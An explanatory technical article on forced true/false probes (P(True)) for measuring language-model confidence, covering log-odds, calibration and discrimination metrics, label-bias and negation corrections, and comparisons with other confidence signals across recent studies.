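# Forced True/False Probes and Temperature Recalibration for Measuring Language-Model Confidence

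## What is a forced true/false probe?

A forced true/false probe measures how confident a language model is in a claim. The prompt presents the claim, often as a question with a proposed answer, and ends so that "True" or "False" is the natural next word. The measurement is the probability that the model assigns to "True" as that next word. This probability is usually called P(True), a name that comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which models graded their own answers.

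Take the question of what the capital of Australia is, with Canberra as the proposed answer. A prompt for it could look like this:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed answer: Canberra
True or false? Reply with one word.
Verdict:
```

Suppose that, after this prompt, a model gives "True" a probability of 0.81 and "False" a probability of 0.11. (These figures are hypothetical, as are all the readings for capital cities below.) The remaining 0.08 goes to other continuations, such as "Yes" or "The". Researchers usually drop that remainder and rescale the two labels' probabilities to add up to one, which gives a P(True) for Canberra of 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.11) = 0.88.

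### From next-token probabilities to log-odds

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, a program picks a token, adds it to the text, runs the model again and repeats. A probe uses only the probabilities from the first run.

Those probabilities start out as raw scores, one per token, known as logits. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

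p(i) = exp(logit i) / sum over all tokens j of exp(logit j)

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of this with a four-word vocabulary, where logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 10 to all four logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which would cancel.

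For the probe this simplifies further. Dividing the probability of "True" by that of "False" cancels the large sum, and what remains depends on two logits alone. The ratio of the two probabilities is the odds in favour of "True", and its natural logarithm is the log-odds, z:

z = ln( p("True") / p("False") ) = logit("True") − logit("False")

For Canberra the odds are 0.81 / 0.11, or about 7.4 to 1, and z is about 2.0. The way back from log-odds to a probability is the logistic function:

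P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

With z = 2, exp(−2) is 0.135, and 1 / 1.135 gives 0.88 again. Published versions of the probe differ mainly in their labels. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) applies the logistic function to the difference between the "True" and "False" logits. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) divides the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which is equivalent.

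Log-odds (z) are useful because they spread out probabilities that lie close together near 0 and 1. Moving from z = 0 to z = 1 raises P(True) from 0.50 to 0.73, while moving from z = 5 to z = 6 raises it only from 0.993 to 0.998. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long-form scientific question answering, found that many models gave P(True) values close to 1.0 and rarely gave intermediate values.

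### Calibration and discrimination

Canberra is the right answer, but we cannot tell from a single item whether 0.88 was too high, too low or about right. That requires many items with known answers, and there are two things to look for.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. If a model gives 100 claims a confidence of 0.8, then about 80 of them should be true, to use the example in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues' *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Discrimination is the ability to rank true claims above false ones, whatever numbers the ranking uses. A score can have either without the other. Here are ten proposed capitals, five of them right:

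| Country | Proposed capital | Right? | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | yes | 0.97 |
| Japan | Tokyo | yes | 0.95 |
| Kenya | Nairobi | yes | 0.93 |
| Peru | Lima | yes | 0.91 |
| Australia | Canberra | yes | 0.88 |
| Turkey | Istanbul | no | 0.78 |
| Brazil | Rio de Janeiro | no | 0.76 |
| Canada | Toronto | no | 0.75 |
| Switzerland | Zurich | no | 0.74 |
| New Zealand | Auckland | no | 0.72 |

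The ranking is perfect, because a cutoff of 0.80 separates all the right answers from the wrong ones. But the lower five scores are very poor as probabilities, since they average 0.75 and none of those answers is right.

The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted as the acceptance threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The table has five right answers and five wrong ones, which make 25 pairs. The right answer scores higher in all 25, so the AUROC is 1. If Canberra had scored 0.77, it would have been below Istanbul, and the AUROC would have been 24/25, or 0.96. Guessing gives 0.5. Since only the order counts, any rescaling that keeps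 the order leaves the AUROC unchanged. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that this holds for temperature scaling, a correction that divides all the logits by one fitted number.

For calibration the most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the items into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the actual share of true claims in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

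ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin / all items) × |share true − average confidence|

With bins one tenth wide, the ten capitals fall into three bins. The first holds four items that average 0.94 and are all correct, a gap of 0.06. Canberra is alone in the second at 0.88, a gap of 0.12. The five wrong answers are in the third, with a gap of 0.75. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.41, where perfect calibration would give 0. Guo and colleagues measure a classifier's confidence in whichever label it picked, but P(True) is always the probability of "True", so a low value for a false claim is a good result.

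A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of true claims on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every bin lies on the diagonal. The capitals would give one point at 0.75 confidence with a share of 0, and two points at 0.88 and 0.94 with a share of 1. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram does not show how many items each bin holds, and the point for Canberra here rests on a single answer. Binning also affects the ECE. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of items, so small differences between ECE figures from different papers mean little.

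The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the reading and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Canberra contributes (0.88 − 1)², or 0.014, and Istanbul contributes 0.78², or 0.61. The average over the table is 0.28. Lower is better, so answering 0.5 to everything would beat the table with a score of 0.25, even though the table's readings rank the claims perfectly. If a claim has a chance q of being true, a reading of p has an expected penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

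Because it punishes both faults, the Brier score splits into parts, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability here is a calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution grows as the share of true claims varies more between bins, and uncertainty depends only on how many claims are true overall. The equation is approximate when the readings are binned. For the capitals, reliability is 0.28, resolution is 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.25. Resolution is as high as it can be with half the answers right, but the calibration error more than offsets it.

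The opposite failure is a score of 0.5 for all ten capitals. Half of them are right, so the ECE is zero, but the score gives no way to tell which half. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a milder case in real data. On 842 questions given to small Qwen2.5 models, the models' verbally stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among repeated samples. Yet agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Only 28% of the answers were right, and the stated confidence, after calibration, had stayed close to that base rate. Reporting ECE without AUROC or a Brier score can therefore make a nearly uninformative signal look excellent.

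P(True) can also get better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones without becoming better calibrated. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) ran the probe on ten open-weight models and found poor calibration, with average ECEs between 0.27 and 0.37 on three benchmarks. Requesting the answer in the language of the question, or of the true/false instruction, raised the AUROC on two of the benchmarks in nearly every model but did not improve calibration on either.

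### Other signals of confidence

Researchers use several other confidence signals, which differ in what they need from the model. Verbalized confidence is the easiest to collect, since the model writes a figure such as "80%" in its reply and only the text is needed. Agreement among repeated samples also needs only text. The experimenter asks the same question n times, which takes n times the compute, and measures the share of replies that give the most common answer. With longer answers, the experimenter must also decide which replies mean the same thing. The probability of the answer's own tokens comes with the answer if the provider exposes token probabilities; *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes their geometric mean. For Canberra, that figure measures how readily the model produces the word, while P(True) measures how the model rates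 the word once it is in the prompt. Classifiers trained on activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, need access to the network's internals and a set of labelled examples. P(True) needs token probabilities and one extra pass through the model, but no training. Wang and Stengel-Eskin count P(True) as a form of verbalized confidence, whereas *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) groups it with methods that require access to the model's probabilities.

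These signals are poor substitutes for one another. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.086 between verbalized confidence and the sampling and activation signals. Kumaran and colleagues compared verbalized confidence with the probability of the chosen option on multiple-choice questions. Verbalized confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the option probabilities, so each measure apparently contains some information that the other lacks.

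### Why force the answer?

The probability of a model's free-text reply is hard to use as a measure of confidence because one answer can be worded in many ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how "computer" and "PC" take probability from each other even where they are the same answer, so a right answer with several common names can lose to a wrong one with a single name. Kadavath and colleagues give a similar reason for showing a model its options. "Washington" is as good an answer as a longer phrase that contains it, so the probability of either string alone depends partly on the wording. A free reply about Canberra could also begin with "Correct", "That's right", or a remark that many people expect Sydney, or it might hedge or decline to judge.

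Using two fixed labels gathers the scattered probability into one comparison. Listing the permitted replies in the prompt can help. Jurafsky and Martin show a template for sorting reviews that offers "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative" and stops just after an opening parenthesis, where little besides P or N can follow. The experimenter then gets a number from one forward pass (a single run of the network over the prompt), and that number carries more information than the label. OpenAI's *Using logprobs*, a guide for programmers, illustrates this with a model that sorts news headlines into categories. The probabilities of the top two tokens show how close the second choice came, which the label alone does not.

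Rescaling to two labels discards the probability of everything else the model might have written. If the Canberra prompt had given "True" a probability of 0.0081 and "False" 0.0011, with the other 99% on the opening words of a refusal, P(True) would still be 0.88. It is therefore sensible to record the two labels' combined probability before rescaling. The top-ranked first token also does not always match the reply that follows. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token readings on multiple-choice questions with the full replies of instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow instructions. The readings misrepresented the replies badly and were more sensitive than the replies to the prompt's format. The paper raises particular concern about sensitive topics, where refusals are likely. Yeom and colleagues accept this gap as a limit on their results and confine their claims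 to the first-token probe.

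## How is the probe run, and which details change the reading?

Some small choices in how the probe is run can change P(True) by 20 percentage points or more for the same claim.

### The steps

The first step is to fix the exact wording of the claim, because even a different name for the same thing can change the reading. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open models correct answers to trivia questions, each in two accepted forms. On average, the models stated confidence 0.11 higher for the dataset's main answer than for the first alternative it lists. The models wrote these numbers out, so they are not token probabilities, but P(True) also depends on the string in the prompt.

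Next comes the prompt. Its labels can be the words "True" and "False" or letters that stand for them. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, use letters. For Canberra, a prompt like theirs would be:

```
Is this statement true or false?

Canberra is the capital of Australia.

A. True
B. False

Reply with A or B only.
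Answer:
```

With a chat model, the experimenter can also write the start of the reply, such as "Answer:", so that only the label is missing. Researchers call this prefilling. One forward pass then gives the log-probability of every possible next token.

A model's vocabulary usually contains each label both with and without a leading space, and the text just before the label affects which version the model is more likely to produce. Plaud and colleagues therefore look up the label tokens separately for each model, in the context of the prompt. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), a study of response bias in 12 open-weight models, adds the probabilities of "Yes" with and without the space, and does the same for "No".

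Suppose that, after the prompt above, a model gives "A" a probability of 0.60 without a space and 0.21 with one, and "B" 0.05 and 0.01. The experimenter adds up the versions, rescales the two totals to sum to one, and then repeats the measurement with the options swapped:

| | A means True | A means False |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Probability of B | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Both labels together | 0.87 | 0.86 |
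| P(True) | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Log-odds (z) | 2.6 | 1.4 |

This model leans towards A. If the lean adds a fixed amount b to the log-odds of A, the two readings are z + b and z − b, and their average is z. Here b = 0.6 and z = 2.0, which corresponds to a P(True) of 0.88. Averaging the two probabilities directly would give 0.87. The difference is small here, but the lean cancels exactly only when the log-odds are averaged, and only if it is equally strong in both orders.

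In both orders, 13 or 14% of the probability falls on neither label. Rescaling in effect divides this remainder between "True" and "False" in the same proportion as the rest. In the first order, P(True) would be 0.94 if the whole remainder belonged to "True" and 0.81 if it belonged to "False". If the two labels held only 1% of the probability, P(True) could, by the same calculation, be almost anything between 0 and 1.

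### What access is needed

With an open-weight model, the experimenter can read every logit. Commercial providers often reveal probabilities for only the most likely tokens, or for none. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) had probabilities for GPT-4o's top 20 tokens. These were enough to compute P(True), but not five of the ten confidence measures they compared.

A short list is a problem when it omits the weaker label. If "A" has a probability of 0.99 and the last of the 20 listed tokens has 0.00001, then a missing "B" has at most 0.00001. P(True) is therefore practically 1, but we know only that the log-odds are at least ln(0.99 / 0.00001), or about 11.5. The missing value barely affects a single probability, but it prevents an exact comparison between two such readings. Labels go missing mostly when readings are saturated, which is when log-odds are most useful.

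Without any token probabilities, the experimenter can force the answer many times at a sampling temperature of 1 and count how often "True" comes up. The standard error of the resulting share is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the true probability and n the number of samples. For a P(True) of 0.88, 50 samples give a standard error of 0.046, and reducing it to 0.01 takes more than 1,000. Extreme readings are harder still. With a P(True) of 0.998, there is a 90% chance that all 50 samples come out "True", and the estimated log-odds are then infinite.

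Some providers let users add a constant to the logit of a chosen token, a setting called logit bias, which makes the measurement more efficient. To test whether P(True) is at least 0.8, one subtracts ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, from the logit of the "True" label and has the model reply with its most likely token. The model replies with that label only if P(True) was at least 0.8 before the subtraction. Plaud and colleagues also add 50 to the logits of both labels, which keeps the gap between them the same but makes every other token very unlikely. In 4,000 test queries on four open models, the reply was always one of the two labels and matched the one that the actual logits implied.

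Repeating this query with a new threshold each time halves the range of possible log-odds. Eight queries narrow a range of −15 to 15 to an interval 0.12 wide, whereas eight ordinary samples at a P(True) of 0.88 leave a standard error of about 1 in log-odds. Plaud and colleagues show that estimating the calibration error of a whole dataset takes only one query per item, with thresholds that differ between items. Binary search needed four or five queries per item to be about as accurate. However, their method doesn't give a reading for any single claim, so it can't measure how one reading changes.

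### Leaning towards a label

The example's 13-point gap between the two orders is realistic. Plaud and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models by swapping the letters, keeping the statements fixed, and measuring how far the probability of the same answer moved. The average absolute shift was 23.2 points for Mistral 7B, 19.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 4.0 for Gemma 2 9B. Their swap changes the order of the options along with the letters, so a preference for "A" and a preference for the first option would look the same.

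Plaud and colleagues randomise the order for every question, so the lean favours neither answer when averaged over thousands of them. But each reading still contains the lean, so for a single claim it is better to run both orders and average the two readings.

Swapping the letters does not remove a lean towards one of the answers themselves. Bhatt and Ivanova, who read token probabilities, gave their models yes/no questions after two worked examples, and all 12 models leaned moderately towards "No". To correct this, their method (also called RBCorr) takes about 100 labelled questions, half with the right answer "Yes" and half with "No". It averages each label's log-probability over this set and subtracts the average from every later reading. With two labels, this comes down to shifting the log-odds by a constant:

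corrected z = z − average z over the balanced set

Here are the results for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Bias is the distance between a model's share of "Yes" answers and the correct share of one half.

| Questions | Version | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | base | 74.2% | 86.6% | 0.203 | 0.009 |
| Arithmetic | tuned | 78.8% | 84.6% | 0.159 | 0.008 |
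| Reading comprehension | base | 59.0% | 87.9% | 0.410 | 0.009 |
| Reading comprehension | tuned | 86.6% | 88.7% | 0.131 | 0.011 |
| Properties of objects | base | 79.0% | 87.0% | 0.185 | 0.011 |
| Properties of objects | tuned | 86.3% | 86.3% | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| Everyday situations | base | 65.9% | 72.5% | 0.305 | 0.018 |
| Everyday situations | tuned | 75.0% | 75.5% | 0.122 | 0.018 |

On reading comprehension, the base model gave the same answer to 91% of the questions. This bias toward one answer, more than poor comprehension, explains why its accuracy was only 59%. The tuned model was less biased and gained less from the correction. Because the correction shifts all log-odds by the same amount, it doesn't change the AUROC on a given set of questions. It improves the accuracy of a 0.5 cutoff and often the calibration.

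Two older methods work similarly. Contextual calibration estimates the lean from prompts with "N/A" or an empty string in place of the question, and batch calibration averages over unlabelled questions. On reading comprehension with the base model, contextual calibration added 11.8 points of accuracy, batch calibration added 26.5, and RBCorr added 28.9, but no method was best on every dataset.

RBCorr assumes that an unbiased model's log-odds would average zero on a balanced set, but this need not be true. A model might easily recognise true statements about capitals, with a z of 4, and be much less sure that false ones are false, with a z of −1. The average is then 1.5, which RBCorr would subtract as bias even if the model had no preference for either label.

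The correction also has to come from the same dataset, model and prompt format as the readings. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction. By that standard, corrections transferred to another dataset in 22% of cases, and to another model or another prompt format in 10%.

### Rewording

Xia and colleagues tested how P(True), computed from token probabilities, changes with prompt wording in 11 models. They wrote ten versions of the instruction for answering a question, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer for the question". For each question, they computed the standard deviation of P(True) across the versions that led to equivalent answers. The standard deviation averaged 0.05 on two datasets and 0.07 on the other two.

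These averages can hide large changes on individual questions. Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered that oxidation occurs at the anode under all ten instructions, but P(True) was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five, a standard deviation of 0.5. If one question in ten behaved like this and P(True) never changed on the rest, the average standard deviation would be 0.05.

The ten versions also use the same wording for the true/false question. For stated confidence, Xia and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 0.014 when they reworded the answering instruction and 0.087 when they reworded the request for confidence. If P(True) behaves similarly, the figures of 0.05 and 0.07 understate its sensitivity to the wording of the probe.

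Rewording the answer had an effect of about the same size. Among sampled answers with the same meaning, the standard deviation of P(True) averaged between 0.03 and 0.06. P(True) differed by 0.23 more between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones, the largest such gap among the ten measures. The gap is zero for a measure that depends only on the question. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B was asked for the capital of Cao Wei, an ancient Chinese state. P(True) was 1.00 for the right answer, Luoyang, in both Latin letters and Chinese characters, and 0.00 for a different answer.

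### The text before the reading

Kim and Kang studied how the preceding text affects a related measure, the probability a model assigns to the answer's own words. Using five models and four datasets, they kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answers scored 0.149 on average after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, a request for a short guess and a probability. The average AUROC also rose from 0.568 to 0.757, with an increase in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the context changed the ranking of the answers as well as their scores.

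Moving "Answer:" from the end of the prompt to the start of the reply had little effect on the AUROC (0.568 against 0.549), but then adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised it to 0.722. The instruction may help because the model is otherwise likely to begin with a full sentence, so even an answer it favours has a low probability as the first words of the reply.

A true/false prompt lists its labels, so it should suffer less from this. The closest test is Kim and Kang's multiple-choice version, where both prompts told the models to reply with a letter. Changing the prompt shifted the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by at most 0.057 for four of the models, but by 0.343 and 0.148 on the two datasets for Qwen3.5-9B. Fixed labels therefore help most models but don't guarantee a stable reading. Kim and Kang recommend reporting the full prompt, including the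 chat template (the markers and default text that a chat model expects around each message) and the point at which the answer begins.

### A claim and its negation

Rescaling makes the probabilities of "True" and "False" add up to one within a single prompt. But the P(True) of "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and the P(True) of "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" come from separate prompts, so they need not add up to one.

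Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, ran this test on stated probabilities, not token probabilities. Their models played agents in a simulated social network, and each prompt contained the agent's previous probability and those of its neighbours. For the negated claim, they replaced every probability p in the prompt with 1 − p. On 2,304 prompts from a simulation with Qwen3-4B, the two answers added up to 1.18 on average. On 48 real claims from fact-checkers, the average sum was 1.19. The average distance from one was 0.33, larger than the average excess of 0.19, because some pairs added up to less than one. The excess came almost entirely from claims the fact-checkers had found to be supported, where the average sum was 1.35, compared with 1.02 for refuted claims.

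Imel and Qi tested whether small models were inconsistent simply because they handle the word "not" badly. They built 24 miniature situations with exactly two possible outcomes, both described without a negation, such as a token being red or blue. Three small models still gave inconsistent answers, and the inconsistency was two to ten times as large as the effect of a paraphrase. It was also very uneven. When the prompt contained evidence about the outcome, the two probabilities added up to exactly one in 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs. The average gap of 0.17 came from the remaining quarter of the pairs, where it was about 0.67.

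A simple repair is to average the probability of the claim, q0, with the complement of the probability of its negation, q1:

repaired probability = (q0 + 1 − q1) / 2

If Canberra gets 0.88 as the capital and 0.30 as not the capital, the sum is 1.18 and the repaired probability is (0.88 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.79. The repair always lowers the Brier score averaged over the two wordings by a quarter of the squared excess over 1, here 0.18² / 4, or 0.008. It can still be less accurate than the better wording, as it is here, since Canberra is the capital and 0.88 is closer to the truth than 0.79. In the simulations, where repaired answers fed into later prompts, the repair beat the better wording at the final round for only one of the three models. Consistency alone is also easy to achieve, since a model that always answers 0.5 passes the test.

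The same correction works for P(True), which is to take half the difference, in log-odds, between the reading for the claim and the reading for its negation. This cancels a bias towards "True" that affects both readings equally, which swapping the letters does not. Using both negation and letter swapping takes four passes per claim. We can't tell from Imel and Qi's figures how inconsistent P(True) would be in the same models.

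### Before or after reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the experimenter can force the answer either before or after that reasoning. Forcing it before takes much less compute, but the measured confidence might not reflect whatever the reasoning adds.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared answers given with and without reasoning by EF-32B, a model trained to forecast news events. They ran each question ten times each way. To skip the reasoning, they began the model's reply with an empty reasoning section followed by the tag that opens the final answer. The answers were short free texts, such as the name of a court or a stadium, rather than "True" or "False".

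The experiment also compared sampling with reading the logits directly. The probabilities of forced answers from a single forward pass correlated at 0.982 with the frequencies of sampled forced answers. Reading the logits took less compute and also revealed plausible answers that never appeared in 50 samples.

The forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% in two other question sets. Although reasoning changed a third or more of the answers, it raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the test questions and by less on the other two sets, so most of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled out. The model's stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the test questions. Forcing the answer cost 50 to 70 times less than reasoning.

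Reasoning mostly made the model more confident, raising the probability of the leading answer on about two-thirds of the questions. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in only 4% of cases and made the same wrong answer more probable in 72%. If true/false probes behave similarly, readings taken after reasoning will be more extreme without being much more accurate. They will also depend on the text the model has just written, because the prompt now includes an argument for the claim.

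Sarfati and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the spread of probability across the forced answers to pick out questions that the model could answer without reasoning. Using it saved 30 to 47% of the generated tokens and kept accuracy within about one point.

Forecasting may be an unusually favourable case for forcing the answer before the model reasons. Many of the prompts included news articles, and when the forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually missing from the model's candidates, so reasoning would have helped little. A long calculation is different, because a single forward pass may not reach the result. A reading taken before the reasoning would then measure how plausible the proposed result looks, and only a reading taken afterwards could reflect whether the steps support it.

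## Does P(True) separate right answers from wrong ones?

P(True) usually separates right answers from wrong ones, but how well depends heavily on the model and the questions. In the experiments below, its AUROC ranges from 0.36, which is worse than guessing, to 0.89.

### The original experiments

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested four language models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Except in one brief experiment, they used base models, which have not been instruction-tuned.

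The team turned to true/false questions after another format failed. Their larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, but those probabilities only measure how likely each option is relative to the others. To test whether a model could detect that every listed answer was wrong, the team replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both dropped, and even the 52B model chose the new option too rarely.

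They then asked the model about one answer at a time. They took the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong answer from each multiple-choice question in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, and asked whether each was "(A) True" or "(B) False". The 52B model was well calibrated on these questions, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes.

Next, the models judged their own answers on five tasks: trivia questions (TriviaQA), guessing the missing last word of a passage (Lambada), arithmetic, math word problems with written solutions (GSM8K), and short computer programs (HumanEval). Kadavath and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1 and put each one into a true/false prompt that opened with the same six hand-written examples for every task. They still call this setting zero-shot because the examples did not come from the tests.

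In this setting, the 52B model's readings separated right answers from wrong ones quite clearly but were poor as probabilities. Typical readings were close to 50%, and in arithmetic almost every answer, right or wrong, scored above 50%.

Including 20 examples from the task in the prompt made calibration much better but changed the AUROC little. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on short-answer tasks and less on word problems and programs. Together, the two changes gave the best Brier score on every task. The five samples could help because they show the model competing answers or because they show how often it gives each one, but the experiment does not separate these effects.

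P(True) got better with model size on almost every task. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than the average answer, and this advantage grew with size.

### Why a model's own answers are harder to judge

The BIG-bench test was easier than self-evaluation because its wrong answers were picked at random from the listed options, and many would have been easy to reject. In self-evaluation, the wrong answers are ones the model produced because it rates them as plausible. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" 70% of the time, "Sydney" 25% of the time and something else 5% of the time. Most of its errors will be "Sydney", the wrong answer it is least able to reject, whereas a random wrong option might be Perth or Lima.

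Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Answers from smaller models were always easier to judge, whichever model did the judging. So the difficulty of judging an answer depends at least partly on how convincing its errors are, and not only on whether the judge wrote it. The prompt also contains no explicit information about who wrote the answer.

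A better model is a better judge, which improves P(True), but it also makes mistakes that are harder to spot. In the 2022 experiments, better judgment outweighed the harder mistakes, since larger models were better at judging even their own answers.

### Readings crowded near 1

With recent chat models, the typical reading is no longer close to 50%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin ran the probe on 1,000 TriviaQA questions with the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B and found that most readings were close to 1. The readings ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.817) but were poorly calibrated (ECE 0.240). Two questions picked at random had a 33% chance of having exactly the same reading, and rescaling cannot separate equal readings. Any cutoff that accepted a useful share of the right answers also accepted at least 24% of the wrong ones.

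Wang and Stengel-Eskin suspect that models are suggestible. When a model has little information about a subject, including a claim in the prompt may raise the probability the model assigns to it. For example, a model that has never learned when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born might assign 60% to 1980 and also 60% to 1990. They point out that this need not be irrational, since someone putting forward a date is weak evidence for it.

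To test the idea, they generated ten candidate answers to each question and added up their P(True) values, with a correction for answers that overlap. Since the candidates exclude one another, the total should not exceed 1. It often did, and it was higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly. If the model could detect that it lacked an answer, those totals would be lower, because every candidate would get a low P(True). Some of the wrongly answered questions had totals near zero, so the model was not suggestible on every question it got wrong.

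Their correction, Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCo), starts by dividing the reading for an answer by the total for the answer and its rivals:

normalized confidence = P(True) of the answer / max(1, total P(True) of the answer and its rivals)

Suppose that P(True) for the capital of Turkey is 0.78 for Istanbul, 0.85 for Ankara and 0.12 for Izmir. Dividing by the total of 1.75 lowers Istanbul's confidence to 0.45. If Canberra gets 0.88 as the capital of Australia, while Sydney gets 0.20 and Melbourne 0.07, the total is only 1.15, and Canberra keeps 0.77. The correction widens the gap between the wrong answer, Istanbul, and the right one, Canberra, from 0.10 to 0.32. It gives less weight to a rival that repeats another rival or does not contradict the answer, as judged by a small separate language model. Without these weights, the correction lowered the AUROC below that of plain P(True).

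DINCo then averages the normalized confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with the answer. With five rivals and five samples per question, these were the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.817 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.785 | 0.236 | 0.244 |
| P(True) divided by the total | 0.853 | 0.171 | 0.190 |
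| DINCo | 0.879 | 0.097 | 0.155 |

The third row uses only true/false readings, so part of the gain comes from comparing an answer with competing answers, not from sampling. Agreement still performed worse than DINCo when Wang and Stengel-Eskin increased the number of samples to 100.

### Showing the rivals together

DINCo uses a separate prompt for each rival answer, while *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) puts all the rivals in one. Cao and colleagues sampled eight answers besides the model's main answer, grouped those with the same meaning, and turned the groups into a multiple-choice question with "None of the above" added. The confidence score was the probability of the main answer's letter. Without the extra samples, only one answer is left to judge, and Cao and colleagues treat that version as P(True).

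They tested seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the seven:

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.737–0.890 | 0.609–0.799 |
| Rivals shown, duplicates not grouped | 0.874–0.914 | 0.741–0.787 |
| Rivals shown, duplicates grouped | 0.924–0.940 | 0.821–0.853 |

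Gemma-3-12B, the weakest model on P(True), gained the most, rising from 0.737 to 0.930 on TriviaQA. Brier scores on TriviaQA also improved, from 0.117–0.215 to 0.072–0.118. Grouping keeps wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" from splitting the probability.

Some of this gain must come from the sampling itself. If all nine answers agree, the prompt lists only that answer and "None of the above", and the lack of alternatives already suggests that the answer is right. The low P(True) for Gemma-3-12B therefore doesn't prove that the model could have done better at judging one answer in isolation. It does show that P(True) can be poor even when other information, easily obtained from the same model, ranks its answers very well.

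### P(True) compared with other signals

P(True) is worth its extra pass through the model only if it adds information beyond the answer's own probability. Agreement among samples is another alternative. The table below gives AUROCs from studies already introduced and two others. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) tested questions about data tables, and *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) looked for better ways to combine many answers from one model.

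| Questions | Model | Source | P(True) | Answer's own probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Qwen2.5-7B | Phalod | 0.886 | 0.753 | – |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-3B | Wang and Stengel-Eskin | 0.826 | 0.764 | 0.808 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | Wang and Stengel-Eskin | 0.817 | 0.819 | 0.785 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | average of 11 | Xia and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.84 | – |
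| SciQ (science exams) | average of 11 | Xia and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.68 | – |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-1.7B | Wang and Stengel-Eskin | 0.720 | 0.774 | 0.780 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Qwen2.5-7B | Phalod | 0.667 | 0.742 | – |
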